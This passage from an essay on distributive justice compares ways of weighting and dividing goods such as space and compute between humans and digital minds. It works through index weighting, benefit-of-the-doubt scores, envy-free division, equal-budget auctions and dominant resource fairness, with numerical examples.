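The method works badly when those who have more of one good have less of another. Decancq and Lugo give an example in which Ann can expect to live to 90 and earns $1,000, while Bob can expect to live to 50 and earns $2,000. The method gives income a weight of 0.71 and health a weight of −0.71, so Bob's short life raises his score. In the two-mind example, either space or compute would likewise have a negative weight. The method doesn't determine which, since reversing both signs leaves the variation in scores the same. Copying minds doesn't change the weights as long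 as everyone holds one of the two bundles, but the weights are already useless. The economist Andrea Brandolini warned against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task", and his warning applies especially to minds that specialise.

Researchers can also estimate weights from reported life satisfaction, by calculating how much it rises with each good. This at least uses evidence of what people value, but the results can be odd. In one of the Flemish calculations, health had a weight of zero, although respondents considered it the most important of the nine aspects. Decancq and Lugo point out that when goods are highly correlated, such calculations can't separate their effects precisely. They add that researchers have to decide which differences between people are part of wellbeing and which to filter out. Schokkaert, who proposed the method, wanted to filter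 out individual quirks so that they couldn't hide the effects of material deprivation. Researchers would have to decide whether being a digital mind is such a quirk. If it is, one set of weights applies to everyone and depends on how many minds of each kind there are. If it isn't, researchers estimate separate weights for each kind and still have to combine them.

### Letting each mind choose its own weights

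Under the method known as "benefit of the doubt", each mind is scored with whichever weights favour it most. Melyn and Moesen introduced it in 1991 to compare countries' economic performance. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008), in *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, build the formula in three steps:

1. Score a country by dividing its weighted total by that of a benchmark country, using the same weights for both.
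2. Take as the benchmark whichever country has the highest total with those weights.
3. Choose the weights that make the first country's score as high as possible.

For a mind *i* with *sᵢ* units of space and *cᵢ* units of compute, this amounts to choosing weights *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, to solve:

maximise *a* × *sᵢ* + *b* × *cᵢ*, subject to *a* × *sⱼ* + *b* × *cⱼ* ≤ 1 for every mind *j*

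The highest possible score is 1. The human with (8, 1) reaches it by putting all the weight on space, and the digital mind with (1, 8) by putting it all on compute. A third mind with (0.5, 7) does best with a weight of zero on space and an eighth on compute, for a score of 7/8. We already knew from dominance that this third mind has less than the digital mind. The human and the digital mind both score 1, so the method doesn't rank them against each other.

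The method goes slightly further than dominance, because it also marks down some bundles that no other single bundle dominates. A mind with (4, 4) scores 0.89, although neither (8, 1) nor (1, 8) dominates (4, 4), because an equal mixture of those two bundles would contain 4.5 units of each good. Lowering the score is reasonable if the mind's trade-off rates are constant. But a robot that needs a unit of compute for every unit of space it patrols would prefer (4, 4) to either of the other bundles, and the method would still score (4, 4) lower.

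Cherchye and colleagues see two main advantages in the method. It passes the unit test, because each holder's weights adjust to the units. And no country can blame a low score on unfair weights, because no other weights would raise it. The second advantage helps in handling complaints, since if a mind scores well below 1 with its most favourable weights, somebody else has more by any weights it might propose. But this doesn't help when two minds both score 1. Decancq and Lugo report a study of 329 American metropolitan areas in which 134 could rank first for quality of life with suitable weights and 59 could rank either first or last. If every area could choose its own weights, presumably all 134 would tie for first place.

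Favourable weights can also differ from preferences. Cherchye and colleagues take a country's good performance in some area as evidence that it gives that area priority, which may be fair for governments that choose their policies. But a mind may have a good only because somebody supplied it. Decancq and Lugo object that people may do well in what is easiest for them rather than in what they most value. If a human with (4, 4) receives (1, 8) instead, the human's score rises from 0.89 to 1, although the bundle's value to the human falls from 40 to 17. The method therefore fails the own-preference test.

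Copying a mind along with its bundle does not change these scores, because the copy adds no new benchmark. Adding a richer mind can change them a lot. Suppose a digital mind with (1, 80) joins the human with (8, 1) and the digital mind with (1, 8). The human still scores 1, but the original digital mind falls to 0.21. The newcomer has so much compute that the original digital mind now scores highest when a unit of space is weighted 11 times as heavily as a unit of compute. The weights meant to favour it are then roughly the reverse of its own preferences.

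Index makers usually limit how much weight anyone can put on one good, but somebody has to choose the limits. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, apply a version of the method to poverty, jobless households, early school leaving and material deprivation in 26 EU countries. Each indicator must have at least 5 percent of the weight, so none can have more than 85 percent. Eleven countries put 85 percent on a single indicator. Lithuania chose early school leaving and came tenth, but it came second from last when all countries used one set of weights chosen to favour the EU average. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge note that comparisons among three or more countries are consistent only if all of them use common weights, so self-chosen weights don't remove the need to agree on weights.

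### Preferences made to order

All methods that draw weights from preferences assume that the preferences exist before the index does. But engineers could build digital minds whose preferences suit an index already in force.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a red button at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such wishes as unreasonable, or count only preferences that a mind endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably meet these conditions too. Humans want love, knowledge and achievement, and engineers could build minds that want close analogues of these and can get them in virtual reality with few resources.

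If an index ranks minds by how far their preferences are satisfied, a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist will rank among the best-off, whatever it owns. An employer could use that ranking as a reason not to pay it. The mind would also have no stake in how much weight the index gives to space or compute, so its maker could have it support any weights without making it less satisfied.

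Designers could also create minds that count as poor on an index. Suppose a company creates nine digital minds, gives each of them (1, 8), and builds them to value space nine times as much as compute. The society also includes one human, and everyone in it now gives space a weight of 0.9. The human's bundle scores 7.3 and each digital mind's scores 1.7, so all the help goes to the digital minds and perhaps, through them, to the company. The digital minds really do want more space, so they are not lying. The complaint is against the company, which created a need that takes many resources to meet and left others to provide them.

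We could ignore preferences that somebody designed. But upbringing shapes human preferences too, and a digital mind may care just as much about a designed preference as about any other. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently. This principle makes excluding all designed preferences harder to defend, though it doesn't determine how much a designed preference should count as evidence of what is good for a mind. We could instead fix the weights before new minds arrive. This would remove the incentive to design minds to change the weights, but later minds with quite different needs would have no influence on them.

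Designed preferences could also protect humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds who would support certain rights and privileges for humans. They think this could be defensible as a compromise, especially if the digital minds endorse it, but question whether it is right to engineer that consent. We accept parents teaching their children to respect existing norms, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to do so. If such a majority approved an index, their overwhelming support would be weak evidence that the index was fair.

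### Giving every preference an equal say

Averaging trade-off rates doesn't require us to compare the strength of different minds' preferences, but adding up their gains and losses does. Several methods try to solve this by putting everyone's values on a scale that gives each individual the same influence. A commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests dividing by the difference between each mind's best and worst possibilities:

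(value of the bundle − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the only possible bundles are (8, 1) and (1, 8), each mind scores 1 with its own bundle and 0 with the other's. Multiplying the digital mind's formula by ten no longer matters. But the scores depend on which bundles we count as possible. If (1, 80) is also possible, the highest value is 89 for the human and 721 for the digital mind. The human with (8, 1) then scores 0.78, and the digital mind with (1, 8) scores 0.08.

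The new possibility also changes what each mind can claim. One more unit of space adds 0.125 to the human's score, while one more unit of compute adds 0.013 to the digital mind's. A government that maximised the total would value the human's extra unit almost ten times as highly. The digital mind's claim to each unit has shrunk because it could benefit from so many units. This is roughly how such methods prevent minds with very strong preferences from taking everything, but being able to benefit from more seems a strange reason to give someone less.

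Shulman and Bostrom make three objections to equal-say methods. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a psychologically complex mind, since it too has a best and a worst state. The methods also ignore emotion and other signs we ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. And they give powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may have no reason to cooperate.

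We could answer the objection about thermostats by requiring a minimum of psychological complexity, but someone would then have to decide where to draw the line and whether all minds above it count equally. Using signs of emotion could also favour humans, because we know these signs mainly from other humans, or favour the digital minds whose makers gave them the most expressive behaviour. The objection about power is weaker as a moral argument. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say that weighting preferences by bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right" and doesn't guide those who want to help the vulnerable.

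Even among minds that clearly count, matching their best and worst possible states may not match everything important. The same commenter imagines one mind whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another for which the ratio is 40. If we match their best and worst states, their neutral points do not match. The commenter would accept this mismatch because we have to choose some scale to say anything about trade-offs between individuals. *Questions about and Objections to* also criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for giving little argument that digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans.

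### The dispute over natural resources

The closest existing debate is about whether everyone on Earth has a claim to an equal share of its natural resources. Deciding whether shares are equal requires comparing farmland with oil or fishing waters, which peoples value differently.

In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, Miller argues that there is no neutral way to measure people's sets of opportunities in a culturally plural world. He compares a village that has a football pitch with one that has a tennis court. We might call them equal because both have a place to play sport, but if one village has a school and the other has a church, it is much harder to find a category in which they are equal. The philosopher Avery Kolers goes further. He thinks cultures can disagree about what land is, as well as how much it is worth. One people may regard a valley as a stock of timber and building plots,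 and another may regard it as a place they belong to. Asking both peoples how much weight a hectare should get already favours the first view.

Hillel Steiner's answer is to use market value. He proposes a global fund into which owners of natural resources would pay what their holdings are worth without improvements, and from which everyone would receive an equal payment. Market value doesn't depend on shared needs, since a farmer and a digital mind can bid for the same field, one to grow wheat and the other to house servers. But demand from others can raise what owners owe, even when it comes from uses the owners don't care about. If digital minds want every site with cheap electricity, people who own a river they regard as sacred will owe more to the fund because someone else could dam it.

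Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, describes a related objection that market values reflect production and consumption, and people contribute to these to different degrees. If demand from digital minds raises a river's value, it isn't obvious that everyone has an equal claim to the increase. Brown accepts that the principle of equal shares can't be applied until its supporters find an adequate way to compare bundles, but argues that one version of the principle could meet three conditions for such a comparison.

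In *Natural Resources*, Chris Armstrong questions whether natural resources should have a separate principle of equality. He argues that the case for equal benefits from them fails unless we define them so broadly that they include every good that matters to justice. Without a separate principle, we would not have to equalise land by itself, and a digital mind with little land might have no complaint if it had enough of other things. But comparing overall shares still requires weighting land against those other things, and Armstrong leaves open which measure to use. Shared needs such as health and nutrition could supply part of a measure among humans, but much less of one for comparing humans with digital minds.

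*Justice, Attachment and Natural Resources* adds that people can have special claims to particular resources because they are attached to them, not only because they have improved them. People have justified taking land from indigenous peoples by arguing that only productive use creates a claim. Claims based on attachment don't depend on shared needs, so they could protect humans from losing their homes to digital minds that would use the land more productively. They could also favor humans, since a digital mind that can move between servers may not be attached to any place.

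Miller (2021) doubts that we should think of natural resources as being like manna, the food that fell from heaven in the Bible. Manna needed only gathering and cooking, and an equal measure for each person was enough for everyone. The comparison fits compute even less well than it fits land, because somebody has to build the hardware. The equal measure also worked because everyone who gathered manna could eat it and needed roughly similar amounts. No single good meets both of these conditions for a human and a digital mind.

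## Dividing goods without an index

People can sometimes agree that a division is fair without agreeing on who got more. If one sibling inherits a house and the other a boat, and neither would swap, they don't need to compare the value of the house and the boat. Humans and digital minds might likewise be able to divide space and compute fairly without ranking their bundles on one scale.

### The envy test

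A distribution passes the envy test if nobody prefers another's bundle to their own. "Envy" here does not imply resentment. The economist Duncan Foley suggested this standard in 1967. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) defines a distribution as fair if it passes the test and is also efficient, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

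The two-mind example passes because each mind values its own bundle at 73 and the other's at 17. The test doesn't require comparing one mind's 73 with the other's, so the result is the same in any units. Giving each mind (4.5, 4.5) also passes, as identical bundles always do, but both minds would like it less. Even the original bundles aren't efficient, because if the human traded its one unit of compute for the digital mind's one unit of space, each would have a bundle it values at 81.

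A mind always envies someone who has more of every good. If the human has (2, 9) and the digital mind has (1, 8), the digital mind envies the human because it values the human's bundle at 83 and its own at 73. Envy doesn't produce the circular ranking that dominance did, because it counts against a distribution without implying that the human is better off.

Because the test avoids a common scale, it misses large differences. Suppose the digital mind has (1, 60) and the human still has (8, 1). The human values the digital mind's bundle at 69, less than the 73 for their own, so the distribution passes. The digital mind now values its own bundle at 541. Measured against the reference bundle (1, 1), the human would score 7.3 and the digital mind 54.1. The human wouldn't envy the digital mind until it had more than 64 units of compute.

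This may be acceptable if we only want to know whether anyone has a complaint, since the human has little use for the extra compute. It is less acceptable if compute can be traded for other things. If somebody would give a unit of space for every two units of compute, the human could turn (1, 60) into 31 units of space, which it values at 279, and so would envy the digital mind. A government also can't use the test to decide which of the two should pay more tax.

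It is also hard to decide what a bundle should include. If it contains only things that can change hands, Arrow's haemophiliac can't envy a neighbour with the same income, even though he has to pay for treatment. If it also includes bodies and abilities, a human might prefer to be an ageless digital mind with (1, 8), and perhaps no transfer of goods could remove that envy. Economists call this the compensation problem. To judge whether they envy the digital mind, the human would also have to imagine life as one, which was the weak point of Kolm's fundamental preferences. The test therefore works best for goods that can change hands, which leaves out some of the largest differences between the two kinds of mind.

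### Auctions with equal budgets

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described castaways who divide everything on a desert island by auction. Each has the same budget, and prices adjust until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. According to an *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian, Dworkin's theory relies heavily on economists' work on envy-free division. In the economists' version, everyone starts with an equal share of every good, then trades in a competitive market. Both outcomes pass the envy test because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle, so nobody prefers another's to their own.

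The auction still weights goods, using prices set by the bidders instead of an official. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, Dworkin measures the resources devoted to one person's life by "how important, in fact, that resource is for others." If nobody else wants a good, one person can have a lot of it without depriving others. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that on Dworkin's view we can't say what an equal share is outside a system of market exchange.

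When one human and one digital mind divide a supply of (9, 9), the human spends its whole budget on space and the digital mind spends all of its budget on compute. The human gets (9, 0) and the digital mind gets (0, 9), which is the efficient outcome they could also have reached by trading. The table shows what happens when more digital minds with the same preferences join, each with its own budget, and the supply stays the same.

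| Digital minds | Price of a unit of space, in units of compute | The human's space | Value to the human | Value to the human of an equal share of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 19 | 1/9 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 99 | 1/9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

With up to nine digital minds, each newcomer only raises the price of compute, and the human keeps all the space. With more than nine, compute would cost over nine times as much as space if the digital minds bought only compute. Since they would give up a unit of compute for nine units of space, they start to buy space too, which keeps the price ratio at nine. With *n* digital minds, the human then gets 90/(*n* + 1) units of space, which is 4.5 when *n* is 19.

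It isn't obvious that the human has a complaint. Its 4.5 units of space are worth nine times as much to it as an equal share of both goods would be, because most other bidders want something else. Each digital mind gets a bundle worth 4.5 by its own formula, the same as an equal share, so the human receives all the gains from trade, even though it loses half its space to copying.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a buyer. The human keeps all nine units of space if the nineteen digital minds are copies that have to share one budget, or if each digital mind adds nine units of compute to the supply. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could vastly outnumber humans in a relatively short time, with growth that would take humans centuries happening within a fraction of a human lifetime. A single auction held before such growth would leave later copies with nothing, while repeated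 auctions would keep reducing the human's share. Neither equal budgets nor the envy test determines whether to hold one auction or many.

Bidders may also gain by lying. Suppose there is one digital mind again, and the human bids as if a unit of space were worth only a fifth of a unit of compute. The price of space falls to a fifth of the price of compute, so the human can buy all nine units of space with a third of its budget and 3.6 units of compute with the rest. The human then values its own bundle at 84.6, up from 81, and the digital mind values its own at 48.6, down from 81. The distribution still passes the envy test by the two minds' true preferences. A single bidder in a large market would affect prices much less, but a company that controlled thousands of digital minds might affect them a lot.

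### Dominant resource fairness

Data centres face a practical version of this problem, because some users' tasks need mostly processors and others need mostly memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule that gives every user the same share of their dominant resource, which is the one they need most relative to the supply.

In their example, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each run of the first user's task needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each run of the second user's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Both want as many runs as possible, and the rule allows fractions of a run.

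1. One run for the first user takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is that user's dominant resource.
2. One run for the second user takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are dominant.
3. If the users get *y* and *z* runs, equal dominant shares require 2*y*/9 = *z*/3.
4. The largest numbers that the supply allows are *y* = 3 and *z* = 2. The first user gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and the second gets 6 processors and 2 GB.

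Each user has two-thirds of its dominant resource. All the processors are in use, and 4 GB of memory is left over.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a general formula. Divide each user's need for every resource by the supply, then rescale the results so that the user's largest need is 1. If *dᵢᵣ* is the rescaled need of user *i* for resource *r*, everyone's dominant share is:

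*x* = 1 / (the largest value, over all resources *r*, of the sum of *dᵢᵣ* over all users)

In the example, the rescaled needs for processors and memory are (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/6). Processors have the larger sum, 3/2, so *x* is 2/3.

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, compares the rule with two alternatives, asset fairness and the equal-budget market. Asset fairness adds up each user's shares of all resources and equalises the totals, much like an index with equal weights. For the same two users, the rules give these results.

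| Rule | First user's runs | Second user's runs | Always at least as good as an equal split? | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of each resource | 2.25 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Asset fairness | 2.52 | 2.16 | No | No |
| Equal-budget market | 4.09 | 1.64 | Yes | Yes |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |

Asset fairness beats the equal split here, but it doesn't always. In another example from Ghodsi and colleagues, a user who needs equal amounts of both resources gets only 43 percent of each, and so would do better with a separate data centre half the size. The market uses all the memory as well as all the processors. But if the second user claims to need 2 GB per run instead of 1, the market gives that user enough for 1.8 real runs instead of 1.64. Under dominant resource fairness, the user gets 2 runs with or without the lie. Users do lie in this way. Ghodsi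 and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, and some users ran pointless loops to qualify.

### What the proofs assume

Ghodsi and colleagues showed that dominant resource fairness has four properties:

- Everyone does at least as well as with an equal split of every resource.
- Nobody prefers another user's bundle.
- No user gains by misreporting what they need.
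- No alternative would help one user without hurting another.

The proofs assume that users need resources in fixed proportions, which economists call Leontief preferences. A user whose task needs 1 processor and 4 GB gains nothing from a second processor without another 4 GB. Under this assumption, no user envies another, because everyone has the same dominant share *x*, so nobody else can have a larger share of that user's dominant resource. Lying doesn't help either. If the lie lowers *x* or leaves it the same, the liar gets no more of its dominant resource. If the lie raises *x*, all the other users receive more of everything they need, which leaves the liar less of some resource that had already run out under honest reporting.

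The human and the digital mind in the two-mind example don't need the goods in fixed proportions, since each would accept enough of one good in place of the other. Suppose instead that the human needs 8 units of space for every unit of compute, the digital mind needs the reverse, and anything extra is useless. With a supply of (9, 9), dominant resource fairness then gives the human (8, 1) and the digital mind (1, 8), so each has eight-ninths of its dominant resource.

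This rule contains an index, although it seems to divide goods fairly without one. As Parkes and colleagues note, it is the egalitarian-equivalent rule of Pazner and Schmeidler, applied to users who need resources in fixed proportions. The reference bundle is the total supply. In the data centre, each of the two users gets a bundle exactly as good for that user as two-thirds of the total supply. Using this reference makes the rule sensitive to changes in supply.

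If the data centre doubles its memory to 36 GB, for example, the first user's three runs take only a third of the memory instead of two-thirds, so that user seems to have fallen behind. To equalise the dominant shares again, the rule moves processors from the second user to the first. The first user ends up with 4.5 runs, and the second drops from 2 to 1.5 because the data centre added memory, even though 4 GB was already unused.

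Other rules can't entirely avoid this problem. Half of the larger data centre would be enough for 4.5 runs of the first user's task or 1.5 of the second's. Together, those runs need all nine processors, so any rule that guarantees each user the value of an equal split must give them exactly those amounts. The second user therefore avoids a loss only if the rule gave it no more than 1.5 runs before the data centre grew. Ghodsi and colleagues report more generally that no rule can be efficient, guarantee the value of an equal split, and ensure that nobody loses when a resource increases. In a mixed society, new housing could therefore leave digital minds with less compute, or new data centres could leave humans with less living space.

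### Later variants

*No justified complaints* (2011) questions whether fairness should be judged by the dominant resource. It argues that fairness is ill-defined because it depends on how people perceive utility, and that definitions of fairness differ in how they count shares. It proposes a rule based on bottlenecks, the resources that run out. In the original example, only the processors run out and the first user has a third of them, so that user could reasonably ask for more. Parkes and colleagues report a later proof that the equal-budget market meets this standard. Choosing what to count is again a choice of index, though a narrower one than setting weights.

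Dominant resource fairness can also leave a lot of resources unused. Suppose nine digital minds and one human with the fixed proportions above share (9, 9). The rule gives the human about 0.99 units of space and each digital mind about 0.99 units of compute. Almost seven units of space then stay empty because no compute is left for the human to use with them. If each digital mind gave up less than a tenth of its compute, the human could use 7.2 units of space. Each digital mind would still have the 0.9 units of compute it would get from an equal split, and nobody would envy anyone else's share.

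Parkes and colleagues proved that such losses are hard to avoid. If we measure total welfare by adding up the users' dominant shares, dominant resource fairness can produce little more than 1/*m* of the highest possible total, where *m* is the number of resources. The same is true of any rule that has even one of the first three properties. They acknowledge that adding up shares requires comparing utility between users, which dominant resource fairness was meant to avoid. Treating a tenth of the space as worth as much to a human as a tenth of the compute is to a digital mind would be a substantial assumption.

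More recent work compares a rule's total only with the best fair total, meaning the highest total from a distribution that is envy-free and at least as good for everyone as an equal split. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) presents a rule for two resources that does better by this standard than dominant resource fairness and keeps all four properties. With *n* users, the best fair total is at most 1 + 1/*n* times the new rule's total, or at most 10 percent higher with ten users. It can be almost twice the total under dominant resource fairness. Ghodsi and colleagues had conjectured that dominant resource fairness was the only "reasonable" rule that guarantees the value of an equal split and makes lying pointless. That now looks doubtful for two resources. Because both rules have all four properties, those properties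 don't single out one fair division.

With three or more resources, the improvement disappears. Lou and Luo prove that every rule with those two properties can fall short of the best fair total by a factor of *m*, even if the rule uses chance. This limit would apply if food were added to space and compute.

Food raises a separate problem because the basic formula assumes that everyone needs at least a little of every resource. Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to users who don't. When a resource runs out, users who don't need it continue to receive the others. This preserves the four properties, but tiny changes in need can then have large effects. If the human in the example with nine digital minds needed no compute, they would receive 7.9 units of space instead of 0.99. The human's share would therefore depend heavily on whether we decided that they need a little compute or none.

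The extended rule can also give users different weights, for example based on how much each contributed to the pool. If the nine digital minds are copies and share the weight of one mind, the human gets (8, 1) again. Parkes and colleagues take the weights as given, so their proofs don't help us decide whether copies should share a single weight.

Other variants relax the assumptions about tasks. Parkes and colleagues consider tasks that can't run in part, which is realistic for a mind that needs a minimum amount of memory to run at all. No rule can then always be both efficient and envy-free, so they allow envy that would vanish if the other user had one task's worth less. Their rule meets this weaker standard, is efficient and guarantees each user the value of an equal split. Users can gain by lying, but they prove that no rule with the other properties can prevent this. *Incentives in Dominant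 Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) lets needs change over time and guarantees each user a chosen fraction of their fair share. *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (2021) covers users who need only a limited amount.

*Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation* comes closest to the two-mind example, because it models users who can replace one resource with another at a constant rate. It reports positive and negative results for the usual properties. The strongest guarantees are therefore for minds with rigid needs, which excludes a mind that could run with either more memory or more processors. It is an open question how many digital minds would have rigid needs.

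### Enough of everything

Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Guaranteeing everyone enough requires a threshold for each good. Suppose a human needs at least 5 units of space and 0.5 of compute, and a digital mind needs at least 0.5 of space and 5 of compute. We can check whether each has enough by comparing the amount of each good with its threshold, without deciding how much compute a unit of space is worth. The human's list of goods can also include food when the digital mind's doesn't, a difference that dominance couldn't handle.

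With a supply of (9, 9), both minds can have enough, and 3.5 units of each good are left over. The guarantee doesn't determine who gets them. An auction could divide the surplus, but then the result depends on prices and budgets again. If thresholds are low and the society is rich, nearly everything is surplus, so the guarantee determines little of the division.

Weights are also necessary when goods run short. Suppose a human has 80 percent of the food they need, a digital mind has 50 percent of the compute it needs, and a government can help only one of them. The digital mind is further below its threshold, but it might just think at half speed, while the human would slowly starve. If the missing resource were memory, the digital mind might not run at all. Comparing percentages treats the two thresholds as equivalent reference bundles, which they may not be. The government could also switch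 the digital mind off and store it until supplies recover, which it can't do with the human. But a government that always made digital minds wait would be assuming that an interrupted life is no great loss to them.

It is hard to say how much compute is enough. A threshold that lets a digital mind think at human speed is based on humans, so it fails the source test. A threshold at the slowest speed that keeps the mind running could leave it with very little experience. The length of life matters too. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which companies frequently delete outdated digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Each mind could have enough compute at every moment and still live very briefly. They think that dying young when one could have lived long might support an especially strong claim to resources.

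They also warn that wages could fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be too little for humans and for outdated digital minds. A guarantee would then matter most but be hardest to keep, because population growth could make claims for support "effectively insatiable". A society with nine units of compute that guarantees each digital mind one unit could not keep the guarantee once a tenth mind existed. It could limit copying or require whoever creates a mind to provide for it. Either rule would protect the guarantee without any weights, but only by controlling who can claim it.

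### What replaces the weights

| Procedure | What it avoids | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Envy test | Comparing the strength of different minds' preferences | That a difference nobody envies needs no correction |
| Equal-budget auction | Weights chosen by an official | Equal budgets, a settled list of bidders and honest bids |
| Dominant resource fairness | Market prices | Needs in fixed proportions, with the total supply as the reference |
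| Guaranteed minimums | Trade-off rates, while supplies are sufficient | Comparable thresholds and a limit on the number of claimants |

The auction and dominant resource fairness also assume that the goods are available to divide and that every claimant starts with an equal claim, or with a weight that somebody has already justified. These assumptions fit a shared data centre or unclaimed land better than a house someone has lived in for years or a processor that a digital mind earned through its work.
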